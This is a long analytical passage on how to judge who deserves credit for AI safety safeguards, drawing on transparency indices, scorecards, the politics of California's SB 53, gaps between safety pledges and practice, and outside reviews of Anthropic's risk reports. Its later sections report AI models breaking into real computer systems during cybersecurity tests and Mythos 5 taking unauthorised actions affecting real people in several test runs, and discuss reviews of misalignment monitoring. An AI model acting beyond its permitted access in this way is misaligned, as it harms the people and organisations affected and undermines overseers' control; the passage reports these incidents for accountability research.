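The transparency index's scores are hard to compare across years because its indicators change. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025, but only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged in the 2025 edition, and 55 were new. The team also tightened several standards and added companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Meta's share of that drop could be estimated by grading its 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators. If they scored 40, then 20 of the 29 lost points would come from the changed indicators and nine from changes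 in Meta's disclosures. Without such a comparison, the cause is clear only in particular cases. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute has been more consistent, carrying over 35 of its 37 indicators from December 2025. Both new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in the current harms domain, so comparisons over time should exclude that domain. But the editions are too far apart to identify what caused a change in grades. Between December and June, SB 53 took effect, New York amended the RAISE Act and Anthropic released Mythos to selected users, and any of these could explain a rise in a company's grade for safety frameworks.

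Dates within that period would narrow the possibilities. Zhu's collection already has most of the dates for frameworks. For other indicators, the scorers would need to record when a company first met the indicator, as well as whether it meets it now.

Comparing domains could also help. The institute maps most of its indicators to provisions of the EU Code and the state laws, but it says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address strategy for existential risk. If companies improved in the domains that the laws cover but not in existential safety, this would suggest that the laws contributed to the improvement. The evidence would still be modest, because controlling very advanced AI is also the hardest problem on the list, and companies might improve more slowly there regardless of legislation.

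Mistral's scores could help test whether European enforcement matters. If it does, the company's scores for risk assessment and safety frameworks should rise once the Commission can impose fines, and rise more than those of companies that had already prepared. If Mistral scores low because it is a young company, its scores should improve gradually, with no jump around the start of enforcement.

### Whether scorecards change companies

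A scorecard may also cause the changes it measures. Much of the evidence for this comes from Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded internet and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression since 2015. Its *Our Impact* reports that 19 of the 22 companies in the fourth edition of the ranking, published in 2019, had made positive changes. This number alone does little to show that the ranking caused the changes, because there was no unranked group for comparison, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, made many companies rewrite their privacy policies.

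Two other kinds of evidence are stronger. An independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives in 2018, and eight confirmed that their companies had made changes to fit the ranking's indicators. They gave the ranking credit that their companies could have claimed for themselves, as Anthropic did when it acknowledged ARC Evals. Some companies' actions also matched specific advice. Telefónica carried out all three recommendations in its 2019 report card, and the African telecoms company MTN named the ranking as a guide for its first transparency report.

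Campaigners may deserve part of the credit for these changes. Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies Respond to RDR's 2015 Corporate Accountability Index* (2016) describes how the advocacy group Access Now wrote to all 16 ranked companies with tailored recommendations. Twelve replied, and many reported improvements. If neither the ranking nor the letters would have been enough alone, a Shapley calculation gives the two organisations equal shares. The communication scholar Lauren Kogen, in a summary published by Ranking Digital Rights (2022), concluded that rankings give activists legitimate, newsworthy and flexible information, but that activists find the data hard to use. A ranking may therefore have less effect if nobody uses it in a campaign.

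The best-documented AI case is the second edition of the transparency index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers kept the 100 original indicators but asked companies to submit reports, whereas for the first edition they had searched for public information themselves. The average score rose by 21 points in about six months. Some of that increase could have come from information the earlier search had missed, but the 14 companies also disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They are very unlikely to have published those particular answers in those months if nobody had asked, so the index passes a but-for test for the disclosures.

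Companies can disclose more without changing their practices, however. Some of the new information was that companies did not use human labour to create training data, and presumably they had not done so before either. The effect also depended on continued cooperation. Only seven companies sent reports for the 2025 edition, and Anthropic and Mistral, which had sent them in 2024, did not.

The 2025 edition of the index may still have influenced what companies say about security. Wang and colleagues found nothing public on the protection of model weights at 11 of 16 companies by the end of 2024, while Wan and colleagues, who created the index, found that 8 of 13 disclosed their measures. Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to make new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, and Wan and colleagues are claiming credit for their own work. But the index team publishes each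 company's report, so anyone can compare its statements with what the company published earlier.

An audit of face recognition had a better design. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study covered software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the three again about a year later, along with products from Amazon and Kairos. The gaps in accuracy between demographic groups had shrunk considerably for the first three companies, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those the first three had started with. This suggests that the original audit, or the publicity around it, made a difference, because a general improvement in the technology should have helped all five. The evidence is not conclusive, because it covers only five companies and includes no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos.

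There is less evidence of the Future of Life Institute's own influence. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and cited the rise in participation. Five of nine companies took part, but xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can take part simply to improve its grade. Interviews with company staff, like those in the 2018 evaluation of Ranking Digital Rights, would be more informative. It would also help to compare how many of the July 2026 edition's recommendations companies adopt before the next edition with how many equally easy measures they adopt that the institute did not recommend.

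SaferAI helped the Emirati firm G42 write its framework, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's ratings, with 24 per cent. SaferAI can claim some credit for the framework, but G42's high rank is poor evidence that ratings improve frameworks, because the people who set the criteria had helped the company.

Scorecards may also influence companies through legislation. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 transparency index contributed to the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models and to a bill in the US Congress. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* quotes the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, who argue that the makers of rankings hope to affect policy by naming an issue and creating categories for assessing it. An investigator could test the claim about the EU by comparing the index's 100 indicators with drafts of the Act from before and after the index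 came out in October 2023. Requirements that appear only in the later drafts and are worded like the indicators would support the claim. Requirements already in the earlier drafts would suggest that the index's creators had drawn on the same debate as the legislators, or on the legislation itself.

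## What actors say about their own role

Credit claiming means stating publicly that one brought about a good result. Max Tegmark's remark that his institute's survey was affecting companies' internal discussions is a mild case. Press releases, company blog posts and fundraising appeals contain many stronger claims. Such statements are the easiest evidence to find, and often the only evidence of why somebody acted. How far to believe them depends on what the speaker stands to gain and on how accurately people judge their own share of joint work when they have little reason to exaggerate, which psychologists have tested.

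### Why the shares exceed the whole

In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly separately asked the husbands and wives in 37 married couples how much responsibility each spouse had for 20 household matters, such as making breakfast, shopping and taking important decisions. A couple's answers, if accurate, would have added up to 100 per cent, but on 16 of the 20 matters the totals tended to be higher. Psychologists have found the same pattern in fundraising groups, academic work and sports teams.

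The couples also claimed too much responsibility for causing arguments, so vanity is not the main explanation for their overestimates. People remember their own contributions more easily than other people's, partly because they were present for all of them. A legislative aide who spent a summer redrafting SB 53 and an engineer who helped write the first safety frameworks did not see each other's work, so both could sincerely overestimate their own part.

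Scaling actors' claims so that they total 100 per cent still rewards exaggeration. Suppose an interviewer asks the bill's author, its sponsors and the governor's office for their shares of the credit for SB 53, and they answer 50, 40 and 40 per cent. Dividing by the total of 130 gives about 38, 31 and 31. If the governor's office had answered 80, its scaled share would have been 47. It is safer to ignore each actor's estimate of its own share and average the other two actors' estimates of it.

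Politicians also claim credit deliberately, and political scientists have studied whether it works. Grimmer, Westwood and Messing (2013), in *The Impression of Influence*, examined how members of Congress claim credit for federal spending. In their experiments, people read messages in which a legislator announced money for the district. The number of messages affected opinions more than the amount of money did, and a large grant earned little more approval than a tiny one. Gerber, Patashnik and Tucker (2022) suspected that people did not know what counted as a large grant. When they told people how a project compared with others, its size did affect how people rated the legislator. This is a reason to give context with any claim about an AI safeguard, since "We tested our model for dangerous abilities" could describe one day of testing or three months of it.

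In *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the legislators who claim the most credit also achieve the most. They used software to classify newsletters, tweets and Facebook posts by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022, and compared the number of credit claims with a score for how far each member's own bills had advanced. More effective members made more claims on all three platforms, but the relationship was weak. The estimates imply that a member with twice the score makes only about 9 to 18 per cent more claims. The number of claims is therefore only slight evidence that someone did some work, and it is a very poor measure of how much they did.

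Members who claimed more credit were no more popular with their constituents, probably because few constituents saw the claims. Simas and colleagues estimate that 1 to 5 per cent of constituents subscribe to a member's newsletter or follow the member online. People who did see such claims tended to believe them. In a 2023 experiment, 1,380 people read posts by invented legislators, one of whom claimed to have "fought to win" $360,000 for daycare centres. More readers thought the claims were true than thought the legislator was saying what voters wanted to hear. In an earlier experiment with 1,000 people, posts that only took a position on an issue helped a legislator about as much as posts that claimed an achievement. If this is also true of companies, a company that talks often about AI safety may get credit for safeguards it has never claimed to have built.

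### Reasons to claim credit, and to avoid it

*Electable Effectiveness* (2026) describes the electoral benefits of being an effective legislator as "far from guaranteed", partly because party loyalty affects how voters judge effectiveness. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation that politicians make claims to win votes. Simas and colleagues suggest that the claims may really be aimed at journalists, interest groups and other politicians, who can check them and punish false ones.

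A company that publicises its safeguards gains customers' trust and can tell legislators that a new law is unnecessary. Regulators who can point to changed behaviour have a better case for a larger budget. Campaigners need to show donors results, and researchers whose proposals become law gain standing, jobs and invitations to advise governments.

Actors do not always want credit for a safeguard. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast recorded after SB 53 became law, Wiener called the fight over SB 1047 "exceptionally painful" and said he had lost supporters over it. Companies also have reason to credit others for changes that people dislike. Microsoft, for example, attributed its less frequent policy reviews to "regulatory obligations". When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for teenagers, it cited regulators' inquiries. That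 looks like an admission against interest because it gave away credit for a safeguard, but it also gave disappointed teenagers someone else to blame.

### Eight accounts of one law

Most of the people involved in SB 53 commented on it within days of Newsom signing it. The Office of the Governor of California published Newsom's account in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). KQED collected statements from companies, campaigners and opponents in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, gave its account in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025).

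| Actor | Role it gave itself | Whom it credited | What other evidence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor Newsom | Called for the experts' report and signed the law | Wiener and the experts | He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier |
| Senator Wiener | Wrote the bill | Newsom, the experts, and AI lab staff and founders who raised the issue with him | He proposed disclosure of test plans in 2023, before the expert group existed |
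| Anthropic | Already followed the practices, and helped "bring industry to the table" | Wiener, Newsom and the experts | Trade associations still opposed the bill |
| OpenAI | "Worked to improve" the bill | | It had asked for a broad exemption |
| Meta | None, but called the law "a positive step" | | The large platforms had taken no position by the 11 September hearing |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | None | | Legislators had narrowed the bill in thirteen ways to address opponents' concerns |
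| Encode | Worked with Wiener and Newsom on the law | Wiener and Newsom | It was in a legal dispute with OpenAI |
| Economic Security California Action | Helped to lead a "multi-year campaign" | Wiener and the other two sponsors | Its release calls the Secure AI Project the "Safe AI Project" |

The actors agree most about the experts. Newsom had an obvious reason to praise a group he had convened, but Senator Scott Wiener and Anthropic praised it too. So did Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, whom Wiener's office quoted before Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener's podcast account is the most useful because it gives him less credit. He said that he built the first version of SB 53 from the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections, and later added recommendations from the experts' report. By that account, the experts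 have a strong claim to credit for the timing of the disclosure duties, but not for the idea. He also said that two of the experts had opposed SB 1047, which probably made their report more useful to him.

Each actor tends to start the story at the point where they became involved. Newsom's account begins with the experts' report, Anthropic's with its own safety policy, and Economic Security California Action's with the campaign. Wiener's begins with dinners at which AI lab employees and founders worried about relying on companies' non-binding pledges. None of these accounts is false, but an investigator who used any one of them to outline a history would settle much of the question of credit before looking at the evidence.

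The omissions are more serious. Newsom's release does not mention the veto, the three sponsors, or the fact that several companies already published safety frameworks. His release, Anthropic's endorsement and the statements KQED collected all omit the compulsory audits that legislators had removed that month. Removing the audits was one of the largest changes to the bill, and nobody has claimed credit for it. In Newsom's release, Wiener does thank the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", which fits the evidence that the governor's staff took part in the September negotiations.

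OpenAI and Encode contradict each other about OpenAI's role in SB 53. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken it. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin recalled that he "literally laughed out loud" at Lehane's claim.

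A letter OpenAI sent while legislators were still negotiating is better evidence than either statement. The letter (OpenAI, 2025) urged Newsom to avoid duplicating other governments' rules and noted that the company had announced its intention to sign the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI's summary, *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, recommends that California treat a developer as compliant if it has a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. According to Goldman, signing the EU Code would also have been enough to count as compliant.

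Lehane and Calvin were therefore describing the same lobbying. Whether it would have improved the bill depends on how one weighs less paperwork against more disclosure. Calvin's description seems closer to the truth, because the exemption would have given up public disclosure, SB 53's main addition to the European rules. OpenAI may have won a smaller concession. The final law lets a state agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, and an OpenAI spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law was "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Dated drafts of the bill would show whether legislators added that provision after receiving the letter.

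Calvin had interests of his own, since Encode had sponsored the bill and had supported some of Elon Musk's arguments in his suit against OpenAI. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Calvin for his private communications about SB 53. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were working with Encode. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career", which makes his criticism credible. But he was mainly objecting to how OpenAI treated its critics, and he did not say who had changed the bill.

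### Safety measures as arguments against regulation

OpenAI's letter used one safety commitment as a reason for exemption from another. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies often do this. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how the designers of file-sharing software tried to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance mechanisms, which put an activity outside the reach of an existing law, from change mechanisms, which help to secure more favourable law in future.

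The examples of avoidance come from privacy. Google and Mastercard, for instance, used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google said that neither company could see the other's personal data, which supports an argument that privacy laws do not apply. The examples of change mechanisms are releasing models openly, testing them for dangerous abilities, and alignment techniques, which train models to behave as intended.

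The argument about testing matters most for safety frameworks. According to Yew and Judge, companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that protection", but describe the science of testing as too young to support binding rules. More research then makes the promises look more credible, while lawmakers keep waiting for the science to mature. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which Dario Amodei called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and a similar 2023 submission by OpenAI. They add that AI companies fund some of the outside research that makes the tests look scientific.

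A defender of the companies could point out that Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques protect nobody, or that companies necessarily adopt them for show. A field can be both useful and immature, and legislators who write a poor test into law may have trouble removing it. Amodei told KQED that he had seen "a good idea at the heart" of SB 1047 but feared that its precise tests would go out of date. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and asked for stronger rules, including more detail about companies' tests and a power for regulators to update the requirements. A company that used testing only to keep legislators away would have had little reason to do this.

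Critics can answer that the theory predicts laws like SB 53, because it leaves the content of the testing to the companies. Wiener said of the law that "it's not mandating what they have to do". Anthropic's endorsement therefore fits both explanations. Better evidence would be whether companies that called testing immature in 2023 and 2024 accept specific legal standards as the tests improve.

There is little evidence that such arguments changed any law. Yew and Judge's best example is Google's 2021 request that the EU exempt open-source software from the AI Act. The final Act largely did so, but other open-source developers wanted the same exemption, so the sequence does not show that Google's request was decisive. Even if it was, a company's lobbying doesn't take away its credit for building a safeguard. An investigator should record the safeguard and how the company used it separately,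 since the company may have strengthened one protection while helping to block another.

### Weighing a statement

Statements made before the outcome is known deserve more weight than later ones. OpenAI's letter shows what the company wanted while it could still get it, and Lehane's post describes the same work after OpenAI had lost most of the argument. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom, who had vetoed its predecessor, signed it. Meta praised the bill after he signed it. An endorsement made before the signing doesn't deserve extra weight if everyone already knows the result. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that OpenAI announced its support for a later group of California bills in the hours before Newsom signed them.

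A statement is also stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's acknowledgement of ARC Evals is a clear example. Wiener's remark that SB 53 "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments is weaker evidence, even though it appears to concede credit, because he made it while asking Newsom to sign the bill, when it helped to present the bill as modest.

Companies have more reason to be accurate when false statements carry legal liability. Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its share registration documents, so lawyers check those documents closely. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The compliance plan that, according to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic published just before the law took effect should therefore be a more reliable account of what the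 company does than an ordinary blog post, though it will be less helpful in explaining why. Lawyers also tend to warn investors about every conceivable risk, so a sentence in a filing saying that regulation might force the company to change its products is weak evidence that regulation did.

Even an author's account of his own law needs checking against the text. On the podcast, Wiener agreed that a developer could comply by admitting it had no safety policy, and said he relied on public embarrassment to discourage this. The statute requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so his answer can apply only to smaller companies.

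The claimed act must also come before its claimed result. Newsom's account meets this condition for the disclosure duties, because the experts reported in June 2025 and Wiener added the duties in July. Anthropic's claim to have helped bring industry to the table is harder to confirm. Its endorsement came too late to have caused the last major amendments, though earlier private conversations might have.

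Claims to be first also depend on how the safeguard is defined. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, a "first-in-the-nation" framework for independent assessments of AI risk. Illinois enacted its audit law in July of that year. To check the claim, an investigator would have to compare the dates and decide whether a framework for assessments is the same safeguard as a duty to be audited.

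The best confirmation of an actor's claims about its own role comes from a rival. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own, which is better evidence for those companies than their own announcements. A rival's failure to dispute a claim is much weaker evidence. *Three Essays on Information and Accountability in American Politics* (Hanley 2022) uses a formal model of elections to show that candidates have less incentive to challenge exaggerated claims than one might expect. Calvin gave one practical reason for staying silent when he told Goldman that he had avoided discussing OpenAI's lobbying in detail until Newsom signed the bill, because he did not want a fight between his organisation and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits.

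## Checking commitments against practice

The people who argued over who had shaped SB 53 all assumed there was something to take credit for. That assumption also needs checking, because a claim of credit for a safeguard implies that somebody ran the tests, switched on the filter or enforced the rule.

Credit for originating a safeguard depends less on whether it was put into practice. ARC Evals could claim credit for the idea of a responsible scaling policy even if no company had ever followed one, and SB 1047 influenced later laws although it never took effect. But anyone who claims to have protected people needs evidence of what was done in practice.

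Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show how far practice can differ from an announcement. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers, programs that block a model from helping anyone build such a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. It had not noticed the problem earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. Dating the safeguard from its launch would therefore be accurate for the public but eleven months too early for contractors.

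### Why policy and practice come apart

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between the policy an organisation displays and what it does. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many offices, policies and programmes because the law, public opinion or a profession treats them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Following them closely can interfere with the organisation's actual business, so managers let policy and practice drift apart, inspect little, and rely on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith".

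A developer might publish a safety framework mainly because serious developers are expected to have one. If so, similar frameworks at twelve companies would be poor evidence of similar practice. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of research on organisations, treats it as one claim that organisations grow alike on paper and as another that they separate their formal policies from their actual work.

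Some gaps between commitments and practice are unintentional. Zhu contrasts decoupling with "structural secrecy", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation for the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a specialised organisation, no one department sees all the deviations from the rules, so nobody adds them up. A filter that is off for eleven months without anyone noticing seems closer to Vaughan's account. The explanation doesn't change whether the contractors' chats went through the filter, but it helps predict what happens next. A company that overlooked a gap will probably close it on finding out, while one that was keeping up appearances may wait until an outsider looks.

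### A ladder of evidence

An investigator can sort the evidence for a safeguard into four levels.

| Level | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A press release, pledge or blog post | Nobody has started work on it |
| Documented | A policy or system card specific enough to check | Staff do not follow it, or it allows exceptions |
| Confirmed by an outsider | A report by an auditor, regulator or tester who examined the practice | The outsider saw only part of it, or it makes no difference to harm |
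| Shown to work | A comparison of results with and without it | The result does not hold for the next model or a cleverer attacker |

Evidence does not always arrive in this order. Researchers can show that a filter works before the company has published a word about it.

The documented level is weaker than it looks, because a detailed policy can leave the company free to ignore it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, graded the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by how strongly they push someone to act, from allowing an action to demanding it. They found requests to test for a few kinds of risk, but no demands. The chief executive could also reject the internal safety group's advice, and helped to lead the board committee that was supposed to oversee such decisions.

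Part of this result comes from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file, and no PDF could demand anything in their sense of the word. The override clause is a better target for criticism, since OpenAI could have written it differently.

### Pledges that weaken

A commitment can also disappear from a document after someone has taken credit for it. Zhu's study of safety frameworks is the best measure of how often outsiders would miss such a removal. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64 per cent of material changes. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30 per cent. Both rates cover eight of the twelve revisions, because xAI published no account of the other four.

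Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them as changes lowers the share to a little under half. Neither percentage measures how much safer or less safe a framework became, since one firm commitment can matter more than ten vague ones.

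Companies were also less open about changes that reflected badly on them. They did not clearly identify 70 per cent of weakenings in their accounts, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Google DeepMind's framework once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a threshold for automated research. A revision removed the number and the dates, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". In 2023, OpenAI committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version made this discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, which would make changelogs patchy without favouring the company, but does not infer intent.

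No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic's Claude models checked these percentages by repeating the whole exercise three times, recoding 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier answers, and coding a sample of fifty. On whether a company had announced a change, the two models that coded the sample agreed with Zhu at only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. On the same sample, however, those models put the share of changes not clearly identified at 52 and 55 per cent, against Zhu's 58, so the broad result does not depend on one coder. Models from one company may still interpret text in similar ways, and Anthropic is one of the twelve developers in the study. A few human coders working from the materials Zhu released could resolve this.

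In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, the best-known case of a weakened pledge. That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode included the change in a list of reasons to doubt the company, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Dario Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards.

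Costly measures are better evidence of sincerity than promises. But the biological safeguards are the ones that had not covered contractors. Amodei wrote six months after that gap ended, so his reply could be accurate about October 2026 but not about 2025.

### What outside reviewers can confirm

METR has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews show how much a reviewer's access matters. In October 2026, three METR staff members examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers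 changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would therefore have given the monitoring too much credit.

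The reviewers' explanation for the low risk matters even more for credit. If the models could not have caused a catastrophe, the safeguards made little difference that year, even though a company may be inclined to credit them for the lack of one. This would be like a bodyguard putting an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned. Monitoring may well matter for later models, and the company can claim credit for that when there is evidence of it.

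An earlier outside review changed the public record. In a review published in May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It published reviews of both the original and the updated text, so a historian can see what changed after its criticism.

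By November METR had much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such thresholds are common in safety frameworks, and they protect nobody if the company is slow to recognise that a model has crossed one. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but cannot retrace its reasoning.

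Outside reviewers have been getting better access to AI companies. From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, and had no veto over their published risk analysis, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to describe such differences in access. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. "Independently reviewed" can therefore mean anything from reading a company's report to working inside its offices, and a credit claim that relies on the phrase should specify what the review involved.

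### Do outside tests produce safeguards?

Evaluation organisations also claim credit for the fixes that follow their tests. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) and published by Harvard's Belfer Center, is the most thorough check on that claim. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

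Of the findings, 179 met the criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86.0 per cent), Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model or a new restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

This definition is demanding, and a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that a company left a weakness unfixed. The company may have repaired it quietly because describing the repair would help attackers, or because its lawyers worried about admitting a defect. It may also have found the problem before the tester did. In either case, the public record would look the same as if the company had done nothing.

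The study gives good evidence that outside testers contributed to mitigations in 25 cases. The true number could be much higher if unannounced fixes are common. It could also be a little lower if some companies thanked a tester for a change they had already planned. The public record supports neither the general claim that testers' work makes models safer nor the claim that companies ignored 86 per cent of serious findings.

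Repeating the tests would narrow the range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 154 unanswered problems no longer appeared in the newest models. Testers could not take credit for all 100, because some flaws disappear whenever a company trains a new model. If half of similar flaws that nobody had reported also disappeared, we would expect 77 of the 154 to have disappeared anyway, which leaves about 23 that could be credited to the testers.

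Any count of published findings would miss some outside influence. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, and that these revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The prospect of METR's review had helped uncover the fourth incident.

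The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a more visible claim to credit. On 4 August it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic responded to the institute by name in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). It had already announced changes to its practices on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), but those changes also responded to its own July incidents. Anthropic also wrote that earlier system cards had described the two model tendencies it blamed. The institute's report probably added pressure to act, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the July incidents. The institute itself no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

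### Testing what users get

Anyone with an account can test a released product without the company's permission. Such tests show what users actually get, including filters that a policy may describe only vaguely. Outsiders can repeat them to find out when a protection appeared, whether it covers users in every country, and whether it later stopped working. An investigator could check whether a law changed a chatbot by comparing its answers to the same questions before and after the law took effect, provided that someone began testing early enough.

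These tests are better at exposing a broken safeguard than at proving that one works. If 300 independent attempts to get past a filter all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1 per cent, but real attackers learn from their failures and share what works. To measure what a filter contributes, a tester also needs results with it switched off. If a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous requests without the filter and four with it, the filter stops 36, and the model refuses the other 60 because of its own training. Usually only the company can arrange that comparison. Government testers sometimes get a model with its protections disabled, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5. Testing that version helps show what the model can do but gives no evidence about the protections.

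Testing the public product would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, because the gap affected contractors' chats. Such testing also cannot show what a company does with models it has not released. Brundage and colleagues call assessments of public products and information "valuable but insufficient" for this reason, and recommend that auditors examine the whole organisation.

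### Laws need checking too

The same four levels apply to legislation. A governor's signing ceremony is an announcement, the statute is a document, and the third and fourth levels are whether companies comply and whether compliance reduces harm. Legislators often claim credit before anyone has checked the last two. Colorado's legislators cut back their 2024 AI Act before its main duties took effect.

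SB 53 is further along, since companies have published documents to satisfy it, but someone has to check whether the companies follow them. The compulsory audits that legislators removed in September 2025 would have given that job to an outsider. Without them, the attorney general has to rely largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the press. Illinois's audits could provide better evidence from 2028 if the auditors get enough access.

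European regulators may already have some of the evidence they need, because signatories of the Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office each update to their framework within five business days. Zhu points out that the office could use these updates to calculate how many changes each signatory leaves out of its own account. The rule deserves more credit if officials read the updates.

Governments have not acted on outside findings much more often than companies have. Casper and colleagues found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Some of the rest may have informed decisions that cited no source, so the caution about quiet fixes applies here too.

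### When a safeguard lapses

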